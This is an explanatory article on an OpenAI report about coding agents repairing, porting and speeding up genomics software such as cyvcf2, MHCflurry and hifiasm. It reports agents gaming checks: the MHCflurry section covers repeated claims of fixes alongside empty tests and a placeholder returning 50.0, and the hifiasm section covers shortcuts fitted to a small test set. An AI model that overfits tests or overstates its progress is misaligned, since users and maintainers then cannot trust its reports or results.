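# OpenAI's Field Report on AI Coding Agents in Scientific Computing

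## The report and the state of research software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes how scientists used AI coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software. OpenAI published the report on 28 July 2026. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands repeatedly until it finishes a task. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, made by its competitor Anthropic. The report collects eight case studies, most of them from genomics, the study of whole genomes.

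The report has twenty-one authors. Three work at OpenAI: Jeremy Li and Andrew Ho, who conceived and coordinated the report, and Suyash Shringarpure. Two are independent researchers, and the rest come from universities, research institutes and companies, including the University of North Carolina, Helmholtz Munich, the Garvan Institute in Australia and the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenAI published the report, and its staff wrote or co-wrote three of the eight case studies.

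Li and colleagues compiled the report from existing projects, which had not been commissioned for it and followed no common protocol. They asked the people who had done the projects to describe the scientific problem, the scope of the changes, what the humans did, what evidence they required before they trusted the result, what came out, what went wrong and where the code is. They then put the accounts into a standard order, checked them for internal consistency and looked at some of the public code and documents. They did not reproduce every benchmark or validate every result, and they leave responsibility for each case's numbers with its authors. The speedups in the report were therefore usually measured by the people who achieved them, and the projects are not a random sample.

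### Why research software decays

The report responds to a complaint that is much older than coding agents. A small academic team writes a program to support one paper. Other laboratories download it, and some years later a whole field depends on code that the team meant as a prototype. Li and colleagues cite Carver and colleagues' 2022 survey of research software in the United States, which describes typical developers as academics with "varying levels of training, ability, and access to expertise".

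Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability* that university funding, hiring and promotion reward new tools, which yield papers, but offer little for maintaining old ones. Even a widely used program can lose its grant. Its documentation is often in a journal article, which isn't updated as the software and the computers it runs on change. The programmers are often graduate students or postdocs on short contracts. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) remarks in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* that when a postdoc leaves, maintaining the software is no longer part of their job.

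Code can also stop working when nobody has changed it, because nearly every program depends on libraries, which are packages of other people's code, and these keep changing. A new release may rename or remove a function, and older scripts that use the function then fail. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) examined thousands of published scripts in R, a programming language popular among statisticians. The average script used 4.3 external libraries, and the number of different libraries per published dataset rose from about 6 in 2015 to about 9 in 2020. The study found no use of R's testing libraries, which let an author check automatically that code still behaves as intended.

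Li and colleagues rely on that study and one other for the size of the problem. Trisovic and colleagues retrieved 2,109 deposits dated 2010 to 2020 from the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. They tried to run the 9,078 R files in these deposits in a clean computing environment under three versions of R, allowing one hour per file and five hours per deposit. A file passed if it ran to the end under any of the three versions. They also ran the files after an automatic cleaning step, which removed file paths that exist only on the author's computer, standardized the text encoding and installed missing libraries. According to the abstract, 74% of the files failed at first and 56% failed after cleaning.

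The 56% failure rate after cleaning is doubtful. The results table in the same article gives a 40% success rate after cleaning, which means 60% failed. In that table, 56% is the share of files that succeeded when the authors combined the best of both runs. The authors also excluded files that ran out of time, about half in each run, so the percentages cover roughly 3,800 files before cleaning and 3,700 after, fewer than the headline number. Still, about three in four of the scripts that did not time out failed to run as deposited.

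The Harvard archive began as a home for social science, but the health and life sciences had the highest success rates in Trisovic and colleagues' breakdown by field, though many of the fields had few files. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, a later study of ecology, found that all the code ran for only 36 of the 133 papers tested, or 27%. Missing or misnamed files were the most common cause of failure, followed by outdated packages and missing data objects.

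The other study comes closer to the software in the case studies. Mangul and colleagues had students install 98 published tools for "omics", the fields that measure genes, proteins or other molecules in bulk. Each installation began on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with nothing left over from earlier attempts, and the students had two hours per tool. When they followed the manual exactly, 57.1% of the tools failed to install. The students could then look for missing libraries and edit the code by hand, and the tools that had failed took an additional 70 minutes on average. Even so, 27.6% of the 98 tools never installed.

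One reason is that manuals left out steps. The average tool needed eight commands to install, but the average manual listed only 3.9. Tools available through a well-maintained package manager, a program that fetches software together with everything it depends on, always installed. The sample is skewed, since about half of it consisted of programs that detect large rearrangements in a genome. But the same team also tested a far broader sample of 36,702 web addresses for software and data resources, taken from papers published from 2005 to 2017. Almost 28% of the addresses no longer worked, including 41.9% of those from before 2012.

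All these numbers measure failures that the user notices. When a script stops or a tool fails to install, the user loses a few hours but doesn't publish a false result. A program that runs without errors but returns a wrong answer can do more harm.

### From the sequencing machine to a list of variants

In genomics such an error has many places to hide, because a result comes out of a long chain of programs.

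The chain starts with a sequencing machine, which cannot read a whole chromosome at once, so the laboratory prepares fragments of DNA. For each fragment, the machine outputs a sequence of letters, called a read, and an estimate of how reliable each letter is. Short reads are typically a hundred or a few hundred letters long, while long reads have thousands. Paired-end sequencing reads both ends of every fragment, producing pairs of reads, while single-end sequencing reads only one end. One human dataset in the case studies has about 186 million reads.

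The next step is alignment, in which a program (the aligner) compares each read with a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species, and finds the position the read most probably came from. The aligner also records a mapping quality, a measure of confidence in that position, which is low when the read fits several places about equally well. The results go into a BAM file, a compressed table of reads with their letters, positions and mapping qualities.

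For DNA, the next step is usually to list the variants, which are the places where the sample differs from the reference. A variant caller searches the BAM file for positions where enough reads differ from the reference to make a sequencing error unlikely. It writes the results to a VCF file, the standard format for variants.

Biologists also sequence RNA, the working copies that cells make of their active genes. They mostly want to know how many reads fall on each gene, which shows how active the gene is. RNA is harder to align in one respect, because cells cut pieces out of an RNA molecule and join what remains. A single read may therefore match two stretches of the genome that lie far apart. Sometimes a researcher wants to work without a reference genome, and an assembler then pieces the genome together from the overlaps between reads.

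Six of the eight case studies have their main program somewhere on this route:

- HI.SIM generates simulated reads.
- hifiasm is an assembler for long reads.
- rustar-aligner is a new version of STAR, a widely used aligner for RNA.
- RustQC runs quality checks on RNA reads after alignment.
- HelixForge puts known mutations into real reads, so that developers can test whether variant callers find them.
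- cyvcf2 is a library with which Python programs read and write VCF files.

The remaining two are MHCflurry, which predicts which fragments of a protein a cell is likely to display to the immune system, and bayesm, which fits statistical models, particularly of how consumers choose between products.

A large cancer study shows the damage that silent errors can do. Published in *Nature* in 2020, it reported that traces of microbial DNA and RNA in tumour samples differ enough between types of cancer for a machine-learning program to tell them apart with very high accuracy. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), one of the papers that Li and colleagues cite as a warning, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the data. They found that flaws in the genome database and in the matching of reads against it had produced millions of false hits, and that most of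 the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. A later processing step had given each cancer type an artificial signature, even for microbes with no reads at all, and the machine-learning program had used this signature to distinguish the cancers. None of these errors had stopped a program from running to the end. *Nature* retracted the study in 2024.

Slow software is a more ordinary problem, but it costs money every day. Li and colleagues note that over the past 10 to 15 years the price of sequencing has fallen much faster than the price of analysing the output, so computing and related labour take up a growing share of a project's budget.

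### How a coding agent works

Li and colleagues attribute many of these weaknesses to a shortage of engineering labour, and coding agents offer that labour. An ordinary chatbot answers a question with text that the user must then act on, while an agentic tool can take the steps itself. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe such tools as able to call on other software, inspect files, run commands, and create or change documents and code. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025.

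A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks for a program to run faster with the same output. The software around the model sends it this request and a list of available actions. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file, and the software carries it out and returns the contents. The model then picks another action, perhaps an edit to the code, then a command to compile the program, then a test. If the compiler reports an error, the software sends the error text back to the model, which uses it to choose the next edit. The loop can continue for minutes or for many hours, until the user steps in or the model reports that the task is complete.

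In *Data Science in the Age of AI*, Linacre (2026) says that the quality of the outcome depends mostly on two parts of the loop. The agent needs a way to get fresh evidence about the task, usually by running code, and a way to check that it is on the right track. A better check makes it safe to hand over a bigger job. Linacre develops Splink, a Python library of more than 20,000 lines that finds records belonging to the same person or thing. One of the jobs Linacre gave an agent was to find out which parts of Splink take the most time and make it faster without changing the results. The agent can check this work by comparing the new results with the old ones.

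Existing research software is promising material for coding agents because even a slow or awkward old program supplies an answer for any input. The old program serves as a reference implementation. The agent writes new code, and a test harness, made up of scripts and data, runs both versions on the same inputs to reveal any differences. The process is weakest at the end, when the model declares the work complete. Contributors to the report found that these declarations were not reliable evidence, and in seven of the eight cases people made the final judgement.

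Li and colleagues cite two benchmarks to show what agents could do by the middle of 2026. On DeepSWE, a collection of about a hundred long programming tasks in five languages, the best agents solved more than half. FrontierSWE includes five tasks that require building a piece of software from scratch, and no agent fully completed any of them. They take this to mean that how much labour agents save depends on the size of the project and on whether somebody can clearly state, and test, what the result should be.

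### Six types of project

The eight cases vary a great deal in size. Li and colleagues sort the work into six overlapping types, roughly in order of growing scope:

1. Maintenance and packaging, which keeps a program easy to install and release on current systems.
2. Targeted optimization, which makes existing functions faster.
3. Compatibility migration, which moves a program from one underlying software framework to another and keeps its released behaviour.
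4. Translation into a new programming language, with the meaning of the code preserved.
5. Performance-oriented rewrites, in which the algorithms change substantially as well.
6. New tools and libraries, or new methods inside existing libraries.

The scope of a task affects the checking as much as the programming. A small optimization should leave the output unchanged, in the strictest case byte-identical, meaning that every character in the file is the same. A computer can confirm that in moments, but a new method may have no earlier output to compare with.

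The table below places the cases on this scale. Most of the translations were into Rust, a fast compiled language that prevents many memory errors. HelixForge moved its work to GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Names beginning with GPT are OpenAI's models, and Sonnet is one of Anthropic's. The model name listed for cyvcf2 comes from OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), the web page that announced the report and has the same title, because Brent Pedersen mentions only "a coding agent" in the case study.

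| Software | Type of project | Agent or model named | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2 | Maintenance and packaging | GPT-5.5 | Brent Pedersen (independent) |
| hifiasm | Targeted optimization | GPT-5.5 | Suyash Shringarpure (OpenAI) |
| HI.SIM | Targeted optimization | GPT-5.2, later GPT-5.6 | Andrew Ho (OpenAI) |
| MHCflurry | Compatibility migration | Claude Code and Codex | Alex Rubinsteyn (University of North Carolina), Sergey Feldman (Allen Institute for AI), Timothy O'Donnell (Open Athena) |
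| bayesm | Translation into Rust, then new methods | Codex with GPT-5.2 | Andrew Bai (University of Chicago), Andrew Ho (OpenAI) |
| rustar-aligner, with svb and kuva | Translation into Rust; svb and kuva are new libraries | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | James Ferguson (Garvan Institute); seven others on rustar-aligner |
| RustQC, with FastQC-Rust and Trim Galore | Performance-oriented rewrite; the other two are translations | None | Philip Ewels and Jonathan Manning (Seqera), Felix Krueger (Altos Labs) |
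| HelixForge | Performance-oriented rewrite for GPUs | GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex | Mamad Ahangari, Varun Goyal and Hassan Masoudi (MinosAI) |

The agent column does not quite match OpenAI's own count. OpenAI writes on its web page that five projects used Codex alone and three combined Codex with Claude Code. If the projects that name only a GPT model ran it in Codex, the five are cyvcf2, hifiasm, HI.SIM, bayesm and HelixForge. That leaves MHCflurry, rustar-aligner and RustQC as the three that would have used both, but only the MHCflurry team describes doing so. Ewels and co-authors never name their agent. Ferguson and co-authors state that Claude Code "was used throughout" their case study, which covers the STAR rewrite and two other programs, and they do not mention Codex.

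If the case study is correct as written, a competitor's agent did the STAR rewrite, one of the largest in OpenAI's report. Some of the eight people on the rewrite may have also used Codex and thought it not worth reporting.

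## Repairing cyvcf2 and MHCflurry inside the original projects

cyvcf2 and MHCflurry both gave good results before any agent touched them. Their trouble lay in the software underneath, which kept changing and took up the maintainers' time. The agents had to replace that foundation and leave the scientific results alone. Both changes went into the original packages, so users received them as ordinary updates.

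### cyvcf2 and a decade of Python packaging

Python is slow at reading very large files, so cyvcf2 reads them with htslib, a library written in C. C code has to be compiled into machine code for a particular processor, operating system and version of Python before it can run. A build and packaging system gathers the tools, runs the compiler, and packs the result into an archive called a wheel, along with the package's name, version and requirements. Users can install a wheel in seconds if one exists for their computer. Otherwise, they have to compile the code themselves.

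Python's own way of doing this has changed several times, as *A modern build-backend for CPython C/C++/Fortran/Cython extensions* recounts. Python gained its first packaging module, distutils, in 2000. The main tool later became setuptools, an add-on that patched distutils as it loaded. Each package kept its build instructions in a small Python program. The installer had to run this program to learn what the package needed, and the program failed if something it needed itself was missing. From 2015 onwards, Python's developers wrote standards that moved this information into a text file, pyproject.toml. An installer can now read the file, download the listed tools into a clean temporary environment and build the package there. Developers can also choose a build tool other than setuptools. One is scikit-build-core, begun in 2022, which leaves the compiling to CMake, a popular build system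 for C and C++.

cyvcf2 is more than ten years old and has lived through versions 2.7 to 3.14 of Python. When Brent Pedersen created it, GitHub Actions, the service that many projects now use to build and test their code automatically, did not exist. Pedersen writes in the case study that most entries in cyvcf2's change history deal with dependencies and build problems. The older installation instructions on GitHub give a taste of them. Anyone compiling the code had to install a list of requirements by hand first, and sometimes delete old files. The instructions for Windows relied on the copy of distutils that came with Python, which Python 3.12 dropped in 2023.

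In March 2024 Alexis Simon, an experienced user, asked a mailing list for help in *packaging python-cyvcf2* after spending nearly a day trying to package cyvcf2 for Guix, another package manager. The build stopped because it could not find "configure", the script that adapts htslib to the user's computer.

Pedersen used an agent to prepare two pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and then merge or reject. One made minor changes to the existing build system. The other replaced it with scikit-build-core and updated the package information, automatic tests and release process. Writing both by hand would have been a lot of work for something the maintainers might reject, but agents reduced that work enough to make offering a choice practical. The maintainers merged only the larger one, pull request 327, and it went into version 0.33.0. Pedersen does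 not say why they chose it, but it was probably because a small patch would have kept the old system going, when the aim was to stop repairing it.

The large change was riskier, partly because the maintainers did not know scikit-build-core well, so Pedersen had other agents review the code alongside the human reviewers. Together they found several small checks to add and some changes that made the build more robust, although Pedersen credits human guidance for its final form. cyvcf2 also had thorough tests written by people. The new build system was not supposed to change how the library handled VCF files, so these tests remained valid, and the project could run them automatically on the newly compiled library. Pedersen writes that without them, it would have been hard to judge the consequences of such a large change.

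The case study gives no figures for time saved, and its statement that maintenance will become easier is a forecast. Development of cyvcf2 has at least continued. Its page on PyPI, the public archive from which most people install Python software, listed version 0.35.0 in November 2026. That release has 37 prebuilt wheels covering Python 3.9 to 3.14 on Linux and macOS. Users who compile the code themselves no longer have to install the Python build tools by hand, but they still need a C compiler and the libraries that htslib depends on. Windows support remains experimental.

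Pedersen expects that people will eventually stop reading the code that agents write, just as programmers no longer read machine code. For now, though, Pedersen warns that a project can move so fast that nobody wants to read its code. Such code may pass its tests and do well in benchmarks but still be a net loss to the community. People also revise software as writing it helps them understand the problem better, and they lose that chance if an agent writes everything at once.

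### MHCflurry and its first, failed port

MHCflurry's problem is harder because its results are numbers from a neural network, and a faulty replacement can produce numbers that look reasonable.

MHCflurry makes predictions about peptides, the fragments left when a cell cuts up proteins. Molecules called MHC class I carry some of these peptides to the cell's surface, where T cells inspect them. A peptide from a virus or a mutated protein can provoke an attack. People have different versions, or alleles, of the MHC genes, and the resulting molecules bind different peptides, so each prediction is for one peptide and one allele. MHCflurry estimates how tightly the peptide binds to the MHC molecule and how likely the cell is to produce the peptide, then combines the estimates into a presentation score. Its developers started it in Jeff Hammerbacher's laboratory at Mount Sinai because the standard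 predictors were closed-source, slow and impossible to retrain on additional data. They wanted to design personal cancer vaccines, which target the mutated peptides on a patient's tumour.

A neural network consists of layers of arithmetic and a large set of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers usually use a library for the arithmetic. MHCflurry began in 2015 with Keras, a library for describing networks, on top of Theano, which did the calculations. In 2017 the team replaced Theano with Google's TensorFlow, a few months before Theano's developers announced that they would stop maintaining it. In 2019, TensorFlow 2.0 changed how programs run by default. MHCflurry could not easily adapt to the change, so it stayed on version 1 until 2020, when it moved to version 2 in a compatibility mode that imitated the old behaviour.

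According to release notes copied by Safety CLI and the dates in piwheels' *mhcflurry*, MHCflurry left the compatibility mode in October 2023. In March 2024 it needed a new release just to stop users from installing TensorFlow 2.16.1, which it did not support until July. The package was still usable, but its maintainers had to publish releases to keep up with TensorFlow's changes. Meanwhile, most open-source models had moved to another library, PyTorch, and the team wanted to move MHCflurry there too.

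Sergey Feldman made the first attempt with agents in early 2025, using aider, an early open-source coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Feldman opened pull request 249, *Torch support part 1* (2025), on GitHub under the name sergeyf. The new code only had to run the example from MHCflurry's instructions, with two alleles and three peptides, and give the same output as before. After about 200 commits (saved changes to the code), Feldman thought there was enough progress to ask for a review.

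The record of the work shows how an agent can keep reworking the same problem. The final step of a prediction called a function named predict_proba, which the new PyTorch code lacked. In five commit messages the agent offered five different repairs, and in several it wrote that the repair should solve the problem. It put one mathematical step, the sigmoid, inside the model and later took it out to apply it separately.

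Some tests also had a name and a description but no content, so they passed whatever the code did. Feldman listed six on 20 January. One was supposed to test percentile ranks, which tell a user how a peptide compares with others. The function that calculated these ranks was a placeholder that always returned 50.0. The new code also used only the first of the several models available for an allele, whereas the original combined them. Feldman knew about these gaps and planned to fill them, but the port never got beyond one component of MHCflurry.

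Li and colleagues quote Feldman's verdict that AI-written code is "incredibly naive" unless a person keeps questioning the agent and demanding more tests. Feldman wrote this in the pull request's opening comment on 12 January, while still intending to continue, and not at its closing, as they report. The branch later grew to 270 commits.

A year later, Feldman thinks the task was "practically impossible until Opus 4.5", an Anthropic model, or its OpenAI equivalent. In this view, the models' ability was the bottleneck, and better software around them would probably not have saved the project, because errors compounded too quickly. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being right and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance of finishing without an error is about 13% (0.99^200). At 99.9% per step, it is about 82%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and tests catch some of them, but a modest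 improvement in a model can still make a large difference to a long job.

Feldman may well be right, but the two attempts cannot prove it, because the successful port used newer agent software, a second agent and a larger set of comparisons as well as newer models.

### The port of 2026

The second attempt ran from late January to mid-March 2026. The team first defined success and built a small dataset to test for it. Claude Code began the port alone. It handled the mechanical part well, replacing TensorFlow's commands with PyTorch's across dozens of files, but small numerical differences remained even after long effort. The team then added Codex, with one agent writing code and the other reviewing it. The agents swapped roles whenever the work stalled or went in an unproductive direction.

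Altogether, the agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. They replaced the network definitions, the calculations and the training code, and the team modernized MHCflurry's use of the NumPy and pandas libraries. The agents also wrote a loader that reads the published models' weights. With the same weights in both programs, any difference in results beyond rounding had to come from the code. Two freshly trained models would have differed even if both programs were correct, because training involves chance.

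The team compared the two versions on 315 combinations of allele and peptide. Binding, processing and presentation scores and percentile ranks all agreed within a small tolerance, which the case study does not specify. The 315 combinations are a reasonable test of the main arithmetic, since a wrong setting in a network usually affects most of its predictions, but a weaker test of code that runs only for unusual inputs. The comparison used already trained models, so it could not reveal a mistake in the new training code.

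Pull request 260, titled "TF to PyTorch (an attempt by robots where humans have failed)", became MHCflurry 2.2.0. The first release candidate, a trial version, appeared on 13 March. According to the release's own description, copied on GitLink, predictions are equivalent and existing workflows don't need to change. The new version raises the minimum Python version from 3.9 to 3.10 and requires pandas 2.0 or later, so people with older installations had to update. The team reports that users adopted it smoothly but gives no numbers.

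### Why two identical-looking networks can disagree

The obstacle in every attempt, whether by humans or agents, was that a PyTorch network could look the same as its TensorFlow original and still give different answers. The team traces some of these differences to the libraries' default settings, such as those for padding in convolutions.

A convolution slides a short window along a sequence and calculates a weighted sum at each position. Take the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and a window of three numbers, all with weight 1. The window first covers 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and then 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. To get an output for every position, the library has to pad the sequence, meaning that it adds something beyond each end. It could add zeros or repeat the end value, and the choice changes the result:

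| Padding at each end | Outputs | Average of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 9 | 7.5 |
| A zero | 3, 6, 9, 7 | 6.25 |
| A copy of the end value | 4, 6, 9, 11 | 7.5 |

All three rows use the same weights, so the old weights would load without an error, and all three versions would run if the next layer only takes the average. The first and last rows have the same average, so a test on this sequence alone would miss the difference between them. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 9 would show it, because their averages are then 10 and 11.25. A port therefore needs a varied set of test inputs, and three peptides would provide little variety.

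PyTorch and Keras also have functions that share a name but calculate different results. The instructions for a tool that converts PyTorch models to Keras, copied on Ecosyste.ms, give the example of the "hard sigmoid", which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. PyTorch divides the input by 6 and adds one half, while older versions of Keras divide by 5 instead. An input of 1 gives about 0.667 in PyTorch and 0.7 in those versions of Keras. The MHCflurry team also found mistakes the agents had made when copying a network's description.

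Computers round every result, so the order of a calculation can harmlessly change the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Two libraries that add in a different order will rarely match exactly, so the team accepted small differences, and somebody had to decide whether a remaining difference was rounding or a bug.

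### Two agents as author and reviewer

The team's first lesson from the project is that two competing agents work better than one. Claude Code and Codex seemed to notice different errors, and changing their roles restarted the work when it stalled. This is plausible, since a model that makes a wrong assumption while writing code may make it again while reviewing. But the team did not run a comparison, and a second copy of Claude Code with no memory of writing the code might have caught many of the same errors.

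But the reviews did not always bring the two agents closer to a finished program. They sometimes led the agent writing the port to add unnecessary code, which introduced subtle bugs. A reviewer can nearly always suggest another check or special case, and agreement between two agents is weak evidence that the numbers are right. The comparison with TensorFlow gave the agents a fixed target independent of their opinions. Even so, the team writes that it took "a great deal of questioning and sanity checking by a human" to reach near-equivalence.

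### Faster training in a pre-release version

After the port, the team used the same two-agent method to work on speeding up the training of new models. MHCflurry predicts binding with a large ensemble of networks, and fitting them is the most demanding step. According to the case study, version 2.3.0 cuts this step from about a week to about an hour on a machine with eight NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs.

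PyPI's *mhcflurry* describes the main changes. The older code copied each batch of data between main memory and the GPU, while the new code keeps the data on the GPU until a network has finished training. The program also sets the number of networks to train at once based on the available hardware, so the same command works on a laptop or on all eight GPUs.

A week has 168 hours, so the claimed speedup is well over 100-fold. The case study does not report what hardware the week-long run used. If it was a single A100, using eight GPUs could account for up to an eightfold speedup, leaving about 21-fold for the improved code. The case study also does not compare the accuracy of models trained the old and new ways, and the 315 combinations do not provide that comparison because they tested only existing weights. Faster training does not help people who only want predictions, since the published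 models are unchanged, but the new version also spreads large prediction jobs over all available GPUs.

The training work was unfinished when OpenAI published the case studies. The MHCflurry case study links to the sixth release candidate of version 2.3.0, and PyPI listed 2.2 as the stable series while the release candidates were coming out.

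## Speeding up hifiasm and HI.SIM without changing their results

hifiasm and HI.SIM did not need repair. Both ran well, and the agents' task was to make them faster. Suyash Shringarpure (hifiasm) and Andrew Ho (HI.SIM), who both work at OpenAI, differed most in how they decided whether a faster version was still correct.

### What a genome assembler does

An assembler has no reference genome to show where each read belongs, so it looks for reads whose ends match. If one read ends in TTGCA and another begins with TTGCA, they may come from neighbouring stretches of DNA, and the assembler can join them. It needs much longer matches than this, because five letters often match by chance.

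The assembler does not know in advance which reads overlap, so it has to consider every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reads. Covering the human genome 30 times over with reads of 15,000 letters takes about 6.2 million reads, or about 19 trillion pairs. Comparing them all letter by letter would take far too long. Assemblers first look up short sequences that two reads share, then link matches that occur in the same order into a candidate overlap, a step called chaining. This removes nearly all the pairs, but each read still overlaps about 60 others, which leaves roughly 190 million overlaps to align.

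For each candidate, the program computes the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The textbook method fills in a table with a cell for every pair of letters, so two stretches of 10,000 letters need 100 million cells. hifiasm uses a much faster method and splits the overlaps into short windows, but alignment still takes a lot of computation, and hifiasm does it repeatedly. It corrects sequencing errors by comparing overlapping reads, by default in three rounds, and then aligns the corrected reads again before joining them.

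The correction is also easy to get wrong. People inherit two copies of each chromosome, and hifiasm tries to reconstruct both, whereas many assemblers merge them into one. When overlapping reads disagree about a letter, the cause may be a sequencing error or a real difference between the copies. hifiasm treats a difference as real only if at least three reads support each version. A careless shortcut in the correction could erase real differences or leave errors in place.

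According to Shringarpure's case study in the report by Li and colleagues, hifiasm can assemble a full human genome in six to eight hours. Many laboratories could benefit from a faster version, since Anaconda's page for the *hifiasm* package shows about 116,000 downloads.

### The hifiasm experiment

hifiasm has 178,086 lines of C and C++ code in 59 files. To find out where it spends its time, Shringarpure used profiling, which measures how much of the running time each part of a program takes. Four tasks dominated: correcting reads, calculating edit distances, working out the individual edits behind each distance, and chaining. Shringarpure gave these results to GPT-5.5 with instructions to reduce the runtime and leave the quality unaffected.

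The agent's proposals first ran on a small development set of synthetic reads (12 million DNA letters, or 12 Mb), which quickly exposed code that did not compile, ran more slowly or gave worse assemblies. Promising proposals were then tested on 200 Mb of data kept separate from development. For this test, the harness started from a clean copy of the source code and timed the original and new versions separately. Finally, Shringarpure tried the optimized code on real reads from chromosome 20 of a person in the Human Pangenome Project.

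| Reads | Original | Optimized | Reduction | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 200 Mb, held out | 816.9 s | 612.0 s | 25.1% | Same score for read order |
| Human chromosome 20 | 734.8 s | 626.6 s | 14.7% | Overlap counts differ by 43 in 10.77 million |

The agent got these gains by avoiding repeated work, improving how the program reads memory, and adding shorter routes through the code for simple, common cases (fast paths). Shringarpure did not test a whole genome, but if the reduction on human reads held for one, a run of six to eight hours would finish 53 to 71 minutes sooner. The case study does not report how often each timing was repeated or how much it varied.

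The gain on real reads was little more than half the gain on synthetic ones. Shringarpure attributes this to the difference between the datasets but doesn't say which feature of the human reads was responsible. One plausible cause is that simulated reads tend to be more regular, so a larger share of them may qualify for the fast paths. Real chromosomes also contain long repeats, where a read appears to overlap with many reads from elsewhere, so the program may spend more of its time in code that the agent did not improve.

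Selection may also have contributed. Several proposals passed the quality check with substantial gains, and the 25.1% comes from the one that did best on the held-out set. The best of several results usually benefits a little from luck, even on held-out data. For someone assembling human genomes, 14.7% is the better estimate.

### Read order as a stand-in for quality

Shringarpure did not require byte-identical output, considering it too strict for this kind of work. But judging an assembly thoroughly is complicated. Developers usually check how long the assembled pieces are, how many letters are wrong, whether known genes are present, and whether the two chromosome copies have been mixed up. Shringarpure needed a quick test that a computer could apply to every proposal, and used one that the computational biologist Gene Myers had suggested.

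The test uses synthetic reads because the simulator records where in the genome each one came from. It ignores reads that lie entirely inside a longer read, since they add nothing to the layout. For the rest, it measures how well their order in the assembly matches their known order along the genome. Shringarpure discarded any new version of hifiasm whose score differed from the original's by more than 0.000000000001.

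This catches the most damaging assembly errors. If a faster version joins two distant parts of a chromosome or reverses a long section, reads end up in the wrong order and the score changes. The new version only has to be as good as the old one, which is a sensible criterion for accepting an optimization.

But reads can be in the right order and still contain wrong letters, so a version that corrected sequencing errors less thoroughly could pass the test with a less accurate genome. The test might also miss a mix-up between the two copies of a chromosome, since the corresponding reads lie at the same positions. And changes that cancel out can leave a single score unchanged. For example, if the score were the share of read pairs in the correct order, swapping the first two of five reads would give the same score as swapping the last two, 9 out of 10, although the assemblies would differ.

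The true positions of the human reads are unknown, so Shringarpure compared the number of overlaps that each version found. The totals differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, or about four per million, and Shringarpure concludes that the assemblies were almost identical. That is likely, but similar totals can include different overlaps. The difference would also be 43 if the new version had lost 1,000 overlaps and found 957 others. Comparing the two lists of overlaps, or the finished sequences letter by letter, would have shown whether the results matched.

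### Optimizing for the test instead of the task

The agent's first proposals were poor. It had only the source code and a general request, and it judged what mattered by the small development set. For example, it suggested reducing the number of correction rounds. This saves time, and the last round may make no visible difference on a small, clean dataset. But on a large genome full of repeats, the remaining errors could make similar sequences harder to tell apart.

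The agent also proposed fixing the size of some data structures to suit the development set, which would let the program skip working out how much memory its input needs. But a human genome is more than 250 times as long as the development set's 12 Mb, so the fixed size could be far too small for the work hifiasm actually does.

Both proposals fit the test instead of the task. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting and guard against it by keeping some data out of training. The same precaution works for code. Using a held-out set, Shringarpure found that many plausible optimizations did well on small inputs but did not carry over to larger ones.

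In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes a similar case with a program that searches text for patterns. An agent with access to a public set of benchmarks spent a month making the program faster, and the result was heavily overfit to them. Luu then warned the agent that there was also a holdout benchmark. The warning alone led it to make the optimizations more general, and performance on the holdout became passable. Shringarpure, by contrast, used held-out data to reject bad proposals.

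More detailed instructions solved the problem in hifiasm. An agent asked only for speed may do less of the job, so the prompt has to specify which shortcuts are unacceptable. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, recalls an earlier experiment that shows how much the wording matters. Woolf repeatedly asked a Claude model to "write better code". The code became faster, but the model also added many useless features, since "better" could mean almost anything.

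Another early mistake was to work on parts of hifiasm that take little time. Doubling the speed of a function that accounts for 5% of the runtime saves only 2.5% of the total, while cutting a fifth from a function that accounts for half the runtime saves 10%. The source code alone does not show how much time each function takes, because that depends on how often it runs and on what data. Once the profiling results showed this, the agent concentrated on the parts that took the most time. Shringarpure describes the process from there on as "fairly hands-off".

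People who install hifiasm have probably not received the faster code. The case study lists a pull request into hifiasm's development branch, but the link leads to Shringarpure's own copy of the project. AgentPedia, a website with guides to coding agents, found on 30 July 2026 that the pull request was still an open draft and had not been merged into the original project. On the web page announcing the report, Li and colleagues name only MHCflurry and cyvcf2 as projects that incorporated the agents' changes. Heng Li of Harvard Medical School, one of hifiasm's developers, is a co-author of the report, so the proposal should at least have been easy to raise with the developers.

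### HI.SIM and the advantage of an exact answer

HI.SIM is a set of C tools for producing synthetic reads, the kind of data that made the read-order test possible. One tool, HImodel, learns the typical lengths and errors of reads from a real dataset. Another, HIsim, takes a known genome and generates reads with similar lengths and errors.

Ho's project was part of a collaboration between OpenAI and the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre. Ho asked GPT-5.2 to find, implement and benchmark optimizations of any kind. This first pass reduced the runtime by 23.72%, and a later pass with GPT-5.6 reduced it by a further 9.5%.

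Together, the two passes cut HI.SIM's running time by about 31%, which matches the 30.97% that Ho reports. This made the program about 1.45 times as fast. After the first pass, HI.SIM needed 76.28% of its original time, and after the second it needed 90.5% of that, so the total reduction is 1 − 0.7628 × 0.905. This is less than the 33% you would get by adding the two percentages, because the second applies to a program that was already faster.

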